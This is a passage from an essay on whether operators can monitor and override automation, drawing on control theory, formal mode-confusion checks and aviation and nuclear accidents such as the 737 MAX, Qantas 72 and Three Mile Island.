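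This test does not measure how strong the input can be. A car with very weak brakes passes as easily as one with good brakes. Kwatny and colleagues used a finer measure, the smallest singular value of the controllability matrix, which shrinks towards zero as the system gets closer to failing the test. They applied it to a computer model based on wind tunnel tests of a 5.5% scale airliner. In a steady climb at 83.78 feet per second, the measure was 0.0019. It fell to 0.0002 at 83.27 feet per second and to zero at the stall point, 83.26 feet per second.

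Controllability improves again past the stall point, but a controller designed for one side of that point fails on the other. Pilots are affected too. Kwatny and colleagues concluded that near a stall, a small disturbance can greatly change how the aircraft responds to the pilot's inputs, so habits from normal flight may no longer work.

The zero comes from a linear approximation and does not mean that the aircraft is lost. The full nonlinear model remained controllable in a weaker, local sense. In one simulation, the researchers let the aircraft stall in a turn and spin for ten seconds, then reset the controls to the values for steady flight at a higher speed. The aircraft recovered after dropping about 1,400 feet. They did not assess whether this would be an acceptable way to recover a real aircraft.

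### The safe set and the performance edge

Control inputs have limits. An aircraft's engine can supply only so much thrust, and its elevator, the control surface that raises or lowers the nose, can turn only so far. Viability theory, the mathematics of keeping a system within bounds, shows the states from which someone can still keep the aircraft safe within these limits.

Kwatny and colleagues began with an envelope, the range of speeds, angles and other values within which the aircraft should stay. The safe set is the part of the envelope from which at least one permitted course of action keeps the aircraft inside. If C is the envelope, U the set of permitted inputs and T the end of the period under study, then

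S = {states x in C for which some input in U keeps the system in C until time T}

An aircraft can be inside the envelope but outside the safe set. All its readings are then within limits, but it will leave the envelope "no matter how clever the pilot or the control system".

To calculate the safe set, engineers give every state a margin, which is positive inside the envelope, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For each starting state, they look for the input that makes the smallest margin along the way as large as possible. If that margin is zero or more, the starting state belongs to the safe set. Solving a Hamilton-Jacobi equation gives the answer for all starting states at once.

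In their example, the model aircraft had to keep its speed between 90 and 240 feet per second and climb or descend at no more than 22 degrees. The safe set excluded one corner of this envelope, where the aircraft is slow and already descending steeply. Even with full thrust and full elevator, the aircraft cannot generate enough lift there to stop the descent from steepening past the limit.

An aircraft that leaves the safe set may still be able to return, so the boundary of that set is not quite the performance edge. *Safe maneuvering envelope estimation based on a physical approach*, a paper from NASA's archive, notes that an aircraft "may be out of control and yet recoverable". It uses the term "survivable flight envelope" for the larger set of states from which a pilot or control system can return the aircraft to safe, steady flight. The performance edge can be defined exactly as the boundary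 of this larger set, beyond which no course of action leads back to safety.

Damage can also change the range of states in which an aircraft can manoeuvre safely. Nabi, Lombaerts and colleagues studied this effect with the same kind of calculation in *Effects of Structural Failure on the Safe Flight Envelope of Aircraft*. A pilot whose aircraft has lost part of a wing may therefore need to stay well within limits that were safe before the damage.

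An exact edge would make it possible to test edge awareness, which Stensson and Jansson consider unmeasurable. Researchers could ask pilots in a simulator how close they are to the point of no return and compare their answers with the calculated distance. They could also compare pilots who are flying with pilots who are only watching. If the theory is right, those flying should judge the distance better, even when both groups have the same instruments. But the calculation grows rapidly with the number of variables, and for their example Kwatny and colleagues reduced an aircraft model from twelve state variables to two.

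The definition of the safe set requires only that a suitable input exist, not that anyone know what it is, have time to apply it or have the skill to carry it out. Kwatny acknowledges part of this problem in *Nonlinear Analysis of Aircraft Loss of Control*, noting that even when a damaged aircraft still has enough steady motions available, holding it in one or moving it to another can be "difficult and nonintuitive".

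### The car and its driver

A car shows how much difference this makes. Suppose it is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. If the driver needs t seconds to respond and the car keeps its speed until then, the distance it needs to stop is

d = vt + v²/2a

where v is the speed and a is the braking rate. The second term, the braking distance, is 625/12, or about 52 metres. A driver who needs 3 seconds to respond uses up another 75 metres first, which makes 127 metres in all.

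Now suppose that the automation fails 100 metres from an obstacle. The car is controllable in theory, because it is in its safe set with 48 metres to spare. But this driver cannot stop it in time, because that requires braking within 1.9 seconds and the driver needs 3. When the brakes come on, the obstacle is 25 metres away, and the car hits it at about 18 metres per second (65 km/h).

The same formula accounts for information and skill. A driver cannot respond to a failure before noticing it, so a missing warning increases t. An inexperienced driver may press the brake too gently, which reduces the deceleration, a. At 3 metres per second squared, the car would need 104 metres to stop even if the driver responded instantly. A designer can also help by lowering the speed, v. At 21 metres per second (76 km/h), the driver who takes 3 seconds to respond could stop just within the 100 metres.

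Each driver therefore has their own safe set, which lies inside the car's and is often much smaller. The car's safe set depends only on its speed, its brakes and the distance to the obstacle. Situated controllability depends on whether the car is within that driver's safe set.

The crash is also perfectly predictable. Anyone who knows the speed, the brakes and the driver's response time can calculate it in advance. Predictability and controllability can occur in any combination:

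| | The operator can control it | The operator cannot control it |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictable** | A car on a dry, empty road with an attentive driver | A solid-fuel rocket booster, which burns in a known way but which nobody can shut down once it is alight |
| **Not predictable** | A sailing boat in gusty wind, which a good sailor can steer without knowing when the next gust will come | A car spinning on black ice |

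Engineers often deal with machines that resemble the sailing boat. In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) point out that control engineers did not need a complete description of a jet engine or a chemical reactor to control it. They measured a few important quantities while it ran and corrected them through feedback. Amo Alonso and Pavone want to treat generative AI models the same way, because no training procedure can list in advance every user, task and setting that a model will meet. An automatic controller would supply the feedback, so it could make a model's behaviour more reliable without giving its operator any new way to intervene.

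### Checking whether an operator can follow the machine

Formal methods can also help protect the operator's ability to intervene. Rushby's *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* describes the machine and the operator's mental model of it as sets of states with transitions between them. A model checker can then search for sequences of events after which the two no longer match. Each such sequence could lead to an automation surprise, in which the machine does something its operator did not expect.

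Combéfis (2013), in *A Formal Framework for the Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions*, developed this approach into a property called full control. He distinguished commands, which the operator gives, from observations, which are events that the machine produces and the operator notices. A mental model allows full control if it meets two conditions after every sequence of events that can occur:

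- The commands that the operator believes to be available are exactly those that are available.
- The operator expects every observation that the machine might produce. Expecting some that never come is harmless.

The SAS crew's mental model did not meet the second condition. The pilots did not know the automatic thrust function existed, so they had no reason to expect the throttle levers to move by themselves.

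Combéfis illustrated the property with a semi-automatic gearbox from earlier work by Degani and Heymann. The driver uses a lever to choose between low, medium and high, and the gearbox shifts by itself among the gears within each level. In the low level, pushing the lever up from either of the two lower gears leads to medium, but pushing it up from the third leads straight to high. A driver who thinks only in terms of the three levels will eventually be surprised. The gearbox has eight internal states, and the driver needs to tell five of them apart: the three low gears, medium and high. Drivers can do this only if they can hear the automatic shifts or see the current gear on a display.

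Some machines can reach two different states through what looks to the operator like the same history. If those states accept different commands, no mental model allows full control. More training will not help, so the designer has to change the machine or its display.

Combéfis also tried the method on a partial model of a Boeing 777 autopilot. The model had too many states to check as a whole, so he analysed fragments and narrowed the ranges of some variables. One fragment, covering parts of speed and direction control, had 7,680 states, but an operator could have full control of it with a mental model of 25 states. In a smaller fragment, showing the selected speed to the pilot reduced the necessary mental model from five states to one.

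The check failed when he also required the operator to know which speed mode the autopilot was in. The same command could lead either to a mode that holds the current airspeed or to one that maintains a target airspeed, and the autopilot could switch from holding to maintaining without showing it. Showing the pilot another variable could remove the ambiguity. The flaw was in a simplified model, so it does not prove that pilots of the real aircraft get confused, but designers can use it to decide where to look for problems. *Automatic Detection of Potential Automation Surprises for ADEPT Models* (Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and Pecheur, 2016) describes how to run such checks in ADEPT, the interface design tool used to produce the autopilot model.

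Full control is still far from situated controllability, because it guarantees that operators know which commands they can give, but not that any of them will help. A driver 40 metres from a wall at 25 metres per second may know what every pedal does and still be unable to stop in time. Combéfis also left out timing and ergonomics, and assumed an ideal operator who never forgets what has happened so far. But his method shows that calculating beforehand need not take control away from operators. Stensson and Jansson object to calculation as a substitute for the operator's control, whereas Combéfis uses it to find designs that would undermine that control.

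### Organisations that cannot see or cannot act

In an organisation, the people who can see a problem often cannot correct it. *Striving for safety* (Flach, Carroll and colleagues, 2015) applies two terms from control engineering to this situation. Observability is the organisation's ability to monitor its own state, and controllability is its ability to change that state.

One of their cases is about slippery floors in American fast-food restaurants. Many chains use enzyme-based floor cleaners, which work only in cold water because hot water deactivates the enzymes. Most people believe that hot water cleans better. In studies by Verma and colleagues, 25 of 36 restaurants used such cleaners, and 62% of the employees who mopped with them said they used warm or hot water. Staff often mop at night, when the manager is away. Each restaurant has so few slips that any one looks like carelessness,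 and the pattern appears only in data from many restaurants, so the employees who could have fixed the problem could not see it. Researchers studying slip-resistant shoes found it by accident. Verma and colleagues recommended, among other things, a dispenser that supplies only cold water.

Staff at the Millstone nuclear power station in the United States could see that maintenance was falling behind under pressure to cut costs, but they could not get the problem fixed. Employees who raised safety concerns reported harassment, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was receiving about 50 allegations a year from them. In 1996 the commission put Millstone on its watch list and ordered its operator to show that all three reactors, by then shut down, complied with their licences before restarting them. A new head of the nuclear programme then began to replace senior managers. When he disciplined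 the manager of the oversight department, many employees took it as an attack on independent oversight, although he had intended the opposite.

Flach and colleagues conclude that authority should match access to information. In a nuclear plant, operators usually know the most about the process and need the authority to act on what they know. In the restaurants, someone has to collect information from many places before anyone can act sensibly. They also borrow a result from control engineering. When the effects of an action take a long time to appear, a controller that reacts strongly to every error tends to overcorrect, so it should make small changes and wait for the results.

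They present all this as a guide to exploring particular organisations and warn against using it as a prescription. The warning is fair, given that they have only two case histories. Terms such as "observability" help identify what was missing at Millstone, but nobody can test a power company for observability by calculating the rank of a matrix, as engineers can for a linear system.

### What an operator has to be able to predict

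A strong argument for predictability, against Stensson and Jansson, is that operators can intervene well only in systems whose responses they can anticipate. To stop 52 metres from an obstacle, a driver has to know roughly what the brakes will do. Flach and colleagues quote the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who holds that any controller, human or automatic, needs a model of the process to control it effectively. Combéfis goes further and requires that the operator always be able to predict the machine's behaviour. On this view predictability is part of controllability, and an operator cannot control a machine that responds differently each time, however many controls it has.

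This defence is convincing, but it applies to how the machine responds to the operator, while Stensson and Jansson's complaint is mainly about predicting which events will occur. The sailor in the gusty wind cannot predict the gusts and does not have to, as long as the boat turns when the rudder does. Operators learn how a machine will respond through consistent controls, accurate displays and practice, not from a list of foreseen events, however long.

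Operators can also learn how a system responds by acting on it. Flach and colleagues give the example of a driver who suspects ice and jiggles the steering wheel to feel what the car does. This supports Stensson and Jansson's view that people learn where the edge is by taking part in control. An operator can therefore start with a rough prediction and improve it if there is time. A driver with a kilometre of clear road can brake gently, feel how the car slows and adjust. But a driver 60 metres from an obstacle at 25 metres per second has a third of a second to begin braking, and must already know how hard to press.

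## Whether the operator's control acts on the machine

In an old car, pressing the brake pedal pushes fluid through a pipe to apply the brakes. In a more automated machine, a computer reads the pedal's position and calculates how the brakes should respond, perhaps while receiving conflicting commands from another computer. A driver who knows exactly how hard to press can still fail to slow the car if the command does not reach the brakes.

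### From the hand to the process

An intervention passes through five steps. The operator moves an input device, such as a lever or a switch. A sensor measures the movement or the force. A computer compares the operator's input with the automation's command and selects one or combines them. An actuator, such as an electric motor, then moves part of the machine, and that part physically affects the process.

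Each step between the operator's input and its effect can fail. There may be no input device, as on a solid-fuel rocket booster. The sensor may register only inputs above some threshold. The logic may override the operator's input. The actuator may have no power, or the operator may have to do its work by hand. The effect may be too weak, as with a ship's rudder at very low speed. Control authority, which is how much effect an input can have on the process, is different from permission to act. A captain may be in sole command of an aircraft whose control column has too little effect to lower its nose.

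An intervention can also work only for as long as the operator maintains it. The captain of SAS flight 751 could hold a throttle lever back, but it crept forward when he let go. Something similar happened to a Boeing 747-400 landing in Tahiti in 1993, in an accident investigated by the BEA. The automatic throttle began a climb just before landing. The copilot pulled the levers back to idle and held them there because he could not find the button to disconnect the system. About two seconds before touchdown, one lever slipped out of his hand and its engine went to full thrust. The aircraft ran off the runway into a lagoon.

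An operator may be able to stop the automation only by switching off something else that they need, as happened on the Boeing 737 MAX.

### The Interflug A310

An airliner's tail has two moving parts that raise or lower the nose. The elevator, a flap along the rear edge, follows the pilot's control column. The stabiliser, the large surface in front of it, moves more slowly and sets the aircraft's balance so the pilot does not have to keep pushing or pulling the column. Pilots call this adjustment trimming. On the Airbus A300, the stabiliser has about three times the area of the elevator, so an elevator at full travel cannot overcome a stabiliser at full travel in the opposite direction.

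On 11 February 1991, an Airbus A310 (a shorter version of the A300) operated by the German airline Interflug was approaching Moscow on autopilot when a controller told the crew to go around, meaning to abandon the landing and climb away. The FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, a web page about a later A300 accident, reports that the crew selected the autopilot's go-around mode at about 1,275 feet, and that the autopilot raised the nose while the pilot pushed the control column forward to limit the climb.

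In most modes, a push of more than 15 kilograms would have disconnected the autopilot, but in the landing and go-around modes no amount of force would. The pilot's push moved the elevator, and the autopilot, which was still set to climb, moved the stabiliser the other way to compensate. The harder he pushed, the more the autopilot trimmed against him, until the elevator was at 14 degrees nose down and the stabiliser at 12 degrees nose up. The electric trim switches on the control wheel neither moved the stabiliser nor disconnected the autopilot in these two modes, as the NTSB (1994) explained in a letter to the FAA.

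When the aircraft climbed through 1,500 feet, the autopilot changed to a mode in which force on the column could disconnect it. The crew were still pushing, so it disconnected. They now had full manual control of an aircraft that was trimmed for a steep climb, and the high thrust of its engines, which hang below the wings, pushed the nose up further. The nose rose to about 88 degrees, the speed fell to 30 knots, and the aircraft stalled at about 4,300 feet. It fell to 1,400 feet, climbed steeply and stalled again. The FAA counted four such cycles, while the BEA's shorter summary mentions three stalls. The crew thought the autopilot was still on. They recovered after reducing thrust and accidentally activating the electric trim. Nobody was hurt.

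Airbus knew of similar events before a China Airlines A300-600 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, on 26 April 1994. In June 1993 it had offered a modification that would let a push of 15 kilograms on the control column disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus classed the change as "recommended", and China Airlines decided to wait until the flight control computers next needed repair. During the approach to Nagoya, the first officer set off the go-around mode by mistake. The crew then engaged the autopilot, and he pushed against it for about 30 seconds. Because the aircraft was unmodified, his push did not disconnect the autopilot, which moved the stabiliser to its nose-up limit. When the captain took over and added thrust to climb away, the nose rose to about 53 degrees and the aircraft stalled. The crash killed 264 of the 271 people on board.

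The NTSB thought the accident would probably not have happened if the autopilot had disconnected when the pilot pushed, or if the crew had received an alert that the stabiliser was moving. It noted that the autopilots on Boeing and Douglas airliners would disconnect in several ways, at any height and in any mode. The French aviation regulator made the modification compulsory that August. In January 1995 the BEA recommended studying how to preserve the pilot's priority over automatic systems in all circumstances, by disconnecting them when the pilot acted against them, warning the crew of the conflict, or both.

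The A300's manual described the override as "conceived in order to protect the pilot against AP [autopilot] abnormal behavior". But at Moscow and Nagoya the autopilots were working as designed. Either crew would have been safe letting the autopilot fly the climb, or with an autopilot that gave up control when they pushed. The danger arose because the pilot's push moved the elevator without cancelling the autopilot command it opposed.

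### Qantas flight 72

The Airbus A330 has no mechanical link between the pilot's sidestick and the elevator in normal flight. The stick sends a signal to computers, which also calculate how close the wings are to a stall. They do this mainly from the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. If this angle gets too high, the computers lower the nose, whatever the pilot does with the stick.

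On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began sending false values. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian investigators' final report, describes how the aircraft's computers guarded against such values. The computers normally averaged the angles of attack from the first two units. If either differed too much from the median of all three, the computers ignored both and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. They then accepted the next readings without comparing them.

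This worked for a single false spike. But if a second spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ran out, the computers accepted it as genuine. That happened at 12:42 local time. The faulty unit gave an angle of 50.6 degrees while the other gave the correct 2.3. The average was about 26 degrees, which would have meant a deep stall. Two protective functions moved the elevator together, one by 4 degrees and the other by 6.

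The captain pulled back on his stick immediately. For about 1.8 seconds this had no effect, and the force of the dive threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 people seriously. The aircraft lost 690 feet before the captain could return it to its altitude. Less than three minutes later it pitched down again, less violently, and this time the stick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds. He flew the rest of the way by hand, using instruments that did not depend on the faulty unit, and landed at Learmonth in Western Australia.

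Neither skill nor quick reactions could have given him control during those intervals, because the logic had already blocked his input. But the designers had limited how much harm such a mistake could do. One protective function worked only at high speed with the flaps and landing gear retracted. Below 500 feet, the other waited two seconds before acting, which was longer than a false reading could last before the computers rejected its source. The ATSB thought it very unlikely that the flaw could have led to anything worse, and knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340. Airbus redesigned the calculation afterwards.

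### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, which made its nose tend to rise at high angles of attack. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the stabiliser to lower the nose. The original MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps retracted, and a high reading from just one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors could activate it. The pilots could stop or reverse it with the electric trim switches on their control wheels, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches (NTSB, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, 2019).

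After Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, its left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than its right one. MCAS lowered the nose for ten seconds and the crew trimmed it up again. This happened more than 20 times in about the last six minutes. For most of that time the captain reversed each movement and the aircraft stayed under control. Then he handed over to the first officer, who trimmed for shorter periods. In the 47 seconds after the next nose-down command, MCAS trimmed the nose down for about 23 seconds in total and the first officer trimmed it up for about eight. When the stabiliser was almost at its nose-down limit, he was pulling the column with a force of 93 pounds (42 kilograms). The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

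Pulling the column would have stopped some other kinds of unwanted trim. Barshi, Degani and colleagues explain in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that a switch at the base of the column normally cuts off the trim motor when the pilot moves the column the opposite way. But MCAS was meant to work while the pilot was pulling, so Boeing made it disable that switch. This is an example of mode confusion, because the same pull could stop the stabiliser or have no effect on it, depending on which function was moving it, and the Lion Air crew had never heard of MCAS.

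Two cut-out switches between the pilots could stop MCAS permanently. The previous day's crew, flying the same aircraft with the same fault, had used them. Their captain set the switches to cut-out, then tried the normal position again. The problem returned almost at once, so the captain cut the motor out for the rest of the flight. The crew trimmed by hand and landed safely.

The switches also disconnected the pilots' own electric trim. On earlier 737s, one of the two switches had disconnected only the automatic commands. After using the switches, pilots could move the stabiliser only by turning a wheel beside their seat that moved it through cables.

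The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used the cut-out switches on 10 March 2019, after two activations of MCAS. But they had not first trimmed the aircraft back to balance, so the captain had to keep pulling to hold the nose up. Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* describes how pulling makes the hand wheel harder to turn, because it moves the elevator and so increases the load on the stabiliser. Higher speed increases the load further. To make the wheel easier to turn, the pilots would have had to pull less and let the nose drop while they were still close to the ground.

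Investigators used a test rig to check whether the trim wheel could be turned by hand with the stabiliser about 2.5 units out of balance, as it was on the accident flight. Even at 220 knots, the wheel was "barely movable" and the tester could not complete one turn, according to passages from the Ethiopian investigators' interim report reproduced in *Ethiopian interim report on Max 737*, a post on a pilots' forum.

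About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two short electric trim commands from the pilots, which suggests that they had switched the motor back on. The commands moved the stabiliser only briefly. Five seconds later MCAS lowered the nose again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

How far the crew contributed is disputed. According to SKYbrary's aviation safety entry *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, they left the engines at take-off thrust. The NTSB (2023) complained that Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to human performance. This criticism has some merit, since the electric trim could still have restored the balance before the crew cut it out, and less thrust would have kept the speed and the load on the wheel lower. But the design required them to trim fully before cutting out the motor, and a crew that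 cut out the motor without trimming first could end up with a control too stiff to turn.

### The pilot assumed in certification

Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. Its safety assessment rested on four assumptions about pilots:

- They would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counteract it by moving the controls in the usual way, without a special procedure.
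- Doing so would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- They would trim immediately to relieve the force on the column.
- They would follow the procedures they had memorised.

The assumptions agreed with FAA rules and guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models. Based on them, Boeing classed the failure as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". This classification determined how reliable the system had to be. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that the assumptions about pilots, together with an incomplete review of what else would happen in the cockpit, had made a single sensor seem acceptable.

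Boeing also tested pilots in a simulator, but it moved the stabiliser directly without simulating the false sensor reading. On the three real flights, that false reading also shook the captain's column to warn of a stall and set off alerts that speed and height readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. The test pilots faced none of these warnings. The NTSB found that the pilots' responses on all three flights, including the one that landed safely, differed from those Boeing had assumed. The assessment therefore counted the override as working on the basis of tests done under much easier conditions.

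### Hard and soft limits

A pilot cannot exceed a hard limit, while a soft limit resists or warns but yields to enough force. Airbus has used hard limits on its fly-by-wire airliners since the A320. In normal mode, these limits prevent the pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees or exceeding a set angle of attack. The Boeing 777 is also fly-by-wire, but its limit on bank is soft. The control wheel pushes back when the bank passes about 35 degrees, and the pilot can bank further by applying more force.

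Hard limits let a pilot react quickly without having to judge exactly how far to move the controls. The captain of the A320 that ditched in the Hudson in 2009 could pull the stick fully back just before touching the water without any risk of a stall. With a soft limit, he would have had to stop pulling in time to avoid one.

One cost is that a pilot may have a good reason to go further. An aircraft pulling out of a dive needs room to curve upwards. At the bottom of the curve its radius is roughly

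r = v² / (g(n − 1))

where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and n is the load on the wings as a multiple of the aircraft's weight. At 200 metres per second, the radius is about 2,700 metres with a limit of 2.5 and about 1,000 metres at 5. Airliners must withstand 2.5 without permanent damage and one and a half times that without breaking, so a pilot who pulls harder is gambling with the wings. But if the alternative is hitting the ground, the gamble may be worth taking. The Boeing 747SP that dived on its way to San Francisco reached about 5 during its recovery and landed with damage to its tail.

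The other drawback of a hard limit is that it depends on sensor data. A designer has to decide what the computers should do when the sensors give conflicting readings. If the computers drop the limit, the pilot loses its protection just when the instruments are unreliable, as on Air France flight 447. If they keep it, they may enforce it against a danger that does not exist, as on Qantas flight 72. Better sensors and cross-checks make both outcomes rarer, but the designer still has to choose which one to risk.

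Soft limits work better when the automation has false data, because a pilot who sees that it is wrong can push past them. But they give a confused pilot less protection, and a force threshold does not distinguish deliberate pushes from accidental ones. In March 1994 the captain of an A310 over Siberia let his son sit in the left seat and move the wheel. The BEA recounts that this overrode the autopilot and the aircraft rolled more and more steeply. The pilots did not understand why until it was out of control. All 75 people on board died, and a limit that did not yield to force on the wheel would have saved them.

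Neither policy fully describes the 737 MAX. The pilot could override MCAS with the trim switches, as with a soft limit, but it could activate again five seconds after the pilot released them. Pulling on the column did not override it. To get lasting control, the pilot had to find the one action that stopped MCAS from reactivating, and that action also disabled the electric trim.

### The case against overrides

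The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shows what an operator can do with an effective override. On 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators of one of the plant's two reactors stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve that had opened to reduce the pressure stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the command to close. After two minutes, emergency pumps started automatically and delivered about 1,000 gallons of water a minute.

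The operators saw a high water level in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the pressure, and thought the system had too much water. They had been trained not to let that tank fill completely. About two and a half minutes after the emergency pumps started, they turned one off and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. About half the core eventually melted. The presidential commission that investigated concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

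Pilots have also done harm with controls that worked. In 2001 the first officer of an American Airlines A300 responded to turbulence after take-off from New York by pushing the rudder pedals hard left and right. The loads broke off the vertical fin, and 265 people died, including five on the ground. The NTSB found that his inputs were unnecessary and excessive, and recommended studying ways to protect the A300-600 and A310 from dangerous pedal inputs at high speed. Romanian investigators found that the causes of a business jet's violent upset included the crew overriding the autopilot and then causing oscillations with their own inputs (Flight Safety Foundation, 2001).

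The US Air Force began equipping its F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system in 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. By the early 2020s it had saved at least ten aircraft and 11 pilots. One was a student who was diving towards the ground at supersonic speed after passing out in a hard turn. More control authority would not have helped him, because he was unconscious.

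This is strong evidence that operators with full authority sometimes defeat a system that is protecting them, and that some emergencies leave no operator able to intervene. It also counts against a simple reading of the Interflug and Nagoya cases, where crews fought autopilots that were operating as their modes required.

### When the automation is at fault

In each of these cases, the automatic system was right or the danger came from the operator's own inputs. The cases show that an override is dangerous when the operator misunderstands the situation, but not what would happen if designers removed overrides and the automation then went wrong. The day before the Lion Air accident, pilots used the cut-out switches to save an aircraft from a system that nothing else on board would have stopped. At Three Mile Island, the leak lasted about two hours and 20 minutes, until staff closed a second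 valve behind the stuck one, which no automatic system had done.

A short calculation shows what the decision depends on. Consider only cases in which an operator and the automation disagree. Let p be the share of these in which the automation is wrong, r the chance that the operator then uses the override and prevents an accident, and w the chance that the operator causes an accident by overriding automation that is right. If every uncorrected automation error ends in an accident, and all accidents are equally bad, it is safer to keep the override when

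pr > (1 − p)w

Suppose the automation is wrong in one out of 100 disagreements with its operators, and the operators prevent an accident in half of those cases. The override is then worth keeping only if operators cause an accident in fewer than about one in 200 of the other disagreements. If the automation is wrong in one disagreement out of ten, the limit rises to one in 18. These figures assume that every uncorrected error ends in an accident. That assumption favours the override, since some errors do not, as when Qantas flight 72 experienced two without crashing.

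Nobody has measured these quantities well. Crews saved one of the three flights on which MCAS activated by mistake, but that is a tiny sample, and the crews had poor information. Three Mile Island and the New York crash show that w is not zero, but not how large it is. Counts of aircraft saved by an automatic system are not enough either, unless someone also counts the times when the system acted but should not have, and an operator stopped it.

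All three numbers also depend on the design. Airbus lowered p by correcting its angle-of-attack calculation. On the 737 MAX, a cut-out that let the pilots keep their electric trim would have raised r. After Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lowered w without taking away the pump controls. It told operators of similar reactors to leave the emergency pumps running until specific conditions were met, such as the cooling water being at least 50 degrees Fahrenheit below its boiling point.

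The F-16 system also has an override, although the system is meant to act when pilots fail to. Its designers ranked avoiding a collision third among its requirements, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. A pilot who thinks the system is pulling up for no reason can cancel the manoeuvre with a switch on the stick.

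## Whether the operator notices the failure and understands the system

The cancel switch on an F-16's stick is useful only to a pilot who notices that the automatic system has taken over and can tell that it should not have. Before operators can use an override, they have to detect that something is wrong, understand what the automation is doing, and know which control would change it. The captain of SAS flight 751, for example, never used his cut-out switch because he did not know about the function it would have stopped.

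A better control cannot make up for what operators do not know. If operators notice half of a machine's failures in time and correctly diagnose four-fifths of those, they will know what to do in 40% of failures, even if the control works every time and however powerful it is.

### Silent failures, mode errors and automation surprises

In a silent failure, the automation stops doing its job without any obvious sign. People who supervise a machine tend to wait for a signal, such as an alarm or a change on a display. But displays mostly show what the automation has done, so when it fails to act there may be nothing new to see. In December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines flight near Miami left the autopilot to hold their altitude while they dealt with a faulty landing gear light. Someone apparently nudged a control column, which switched off the altitude hold, and the aircraft began to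 descend slowly. A short chime sounded as it left its altitude, but nobody in the cockpit reacted, and the aircraft crashed in the Everglades.

A mode error is a command that would be right in one mode but is wrong in the mode the machine is in. A slide presentation by SA Technologies, Mica Endsley's company, lists the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in 1992 as a possible example. The crew may have entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. On the A320, pilots set both values with the same knob, and a separate button selects which one the knob sets. At 150 knots, a 3.3-degree path loses about 880 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have descended almost four times as fast as the crew intended. They might not have noticed the mistake by checking the digits they had dialled, since those were the digits they wanted.

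Automation surprises often occur when a machine changes mode by itself because some condition was met, and the operator either did not know about the condition or did not see the change. The Interflug crew, for example, did not realise that their autopilot had changed mode and disconnected. A mode error can also surprise the operator, when the machine carries out a command as its current mode defines it and not as the operator meant it.

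Mode errors and automation surprises can occur without anything breaking. Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, therefore argues that human factors specialists should focus on how the interface shows the automation's state and behaviour, both when the automation fails and when it works as designed. This argument fits the Interflug case well.

### How automation hides a growing fault

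Bainbridge warned that automation can camouflage a fault by compensating for it. This happened on the Boeing 747SP that lost power in one engine, and something similar happened on an Air Transat A330 that leaked fuel over the Atlantic in 2001. An automatic transfer from a tank in the tail partly refilled the leaking side, which delayed the fuel imbalance warning.

Suppose ice or a fuel imbalance pulls an aircraft to one side, and the autopilot needs another 2% of the controls' full travel every minute to correct for it. After 40 minutes the autopilot is using 80% of the travel and still holding the heading perfectly. After 50 minutes the controls reach their limit and the aircraft starts to turn. A pilot who watches only the heading won't notice the fault until then, when the controls have no travel left to correct it.

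The autopilot may disconnect before then. If it disconnects after 40 minutes, the pilot must immediately hold the controls at 80% of their travel in one direction, with only 20% left. A display of how much control the autopilot was applying would have shown 20% after ten minutes. A pilot flying by hand would have felt the growing effort needed to fly straight.

### Experiments on taking over after a failure

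Accidents show that operators can lose track of an automated system, but only experiments can show whether more automation makes this more likely. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task using an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions. They varied how much control people kept and then made the program fail. The amount of control people had kept strongly affected their awareness of the situation, and those with less awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure.

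The two researchers thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone who chooses a route has to compare the alternatives and so learns why one is better, but someone watching a program choose can look at the same map without comparing anything. If this explanation is right, giving supervisors more information will not be enough to keep them ready, because they may have no reason to think about it.

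A later experiment suggests that the effect depends on which part of the task the machine takes over. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), 30 people performed a dynamic control task at various levels of automation. Automation improved performance most when the computer carried out the actions, but people who had handed over that part recovered less well when the automation failed. Their situation awareness improved when the computer made the decisions.

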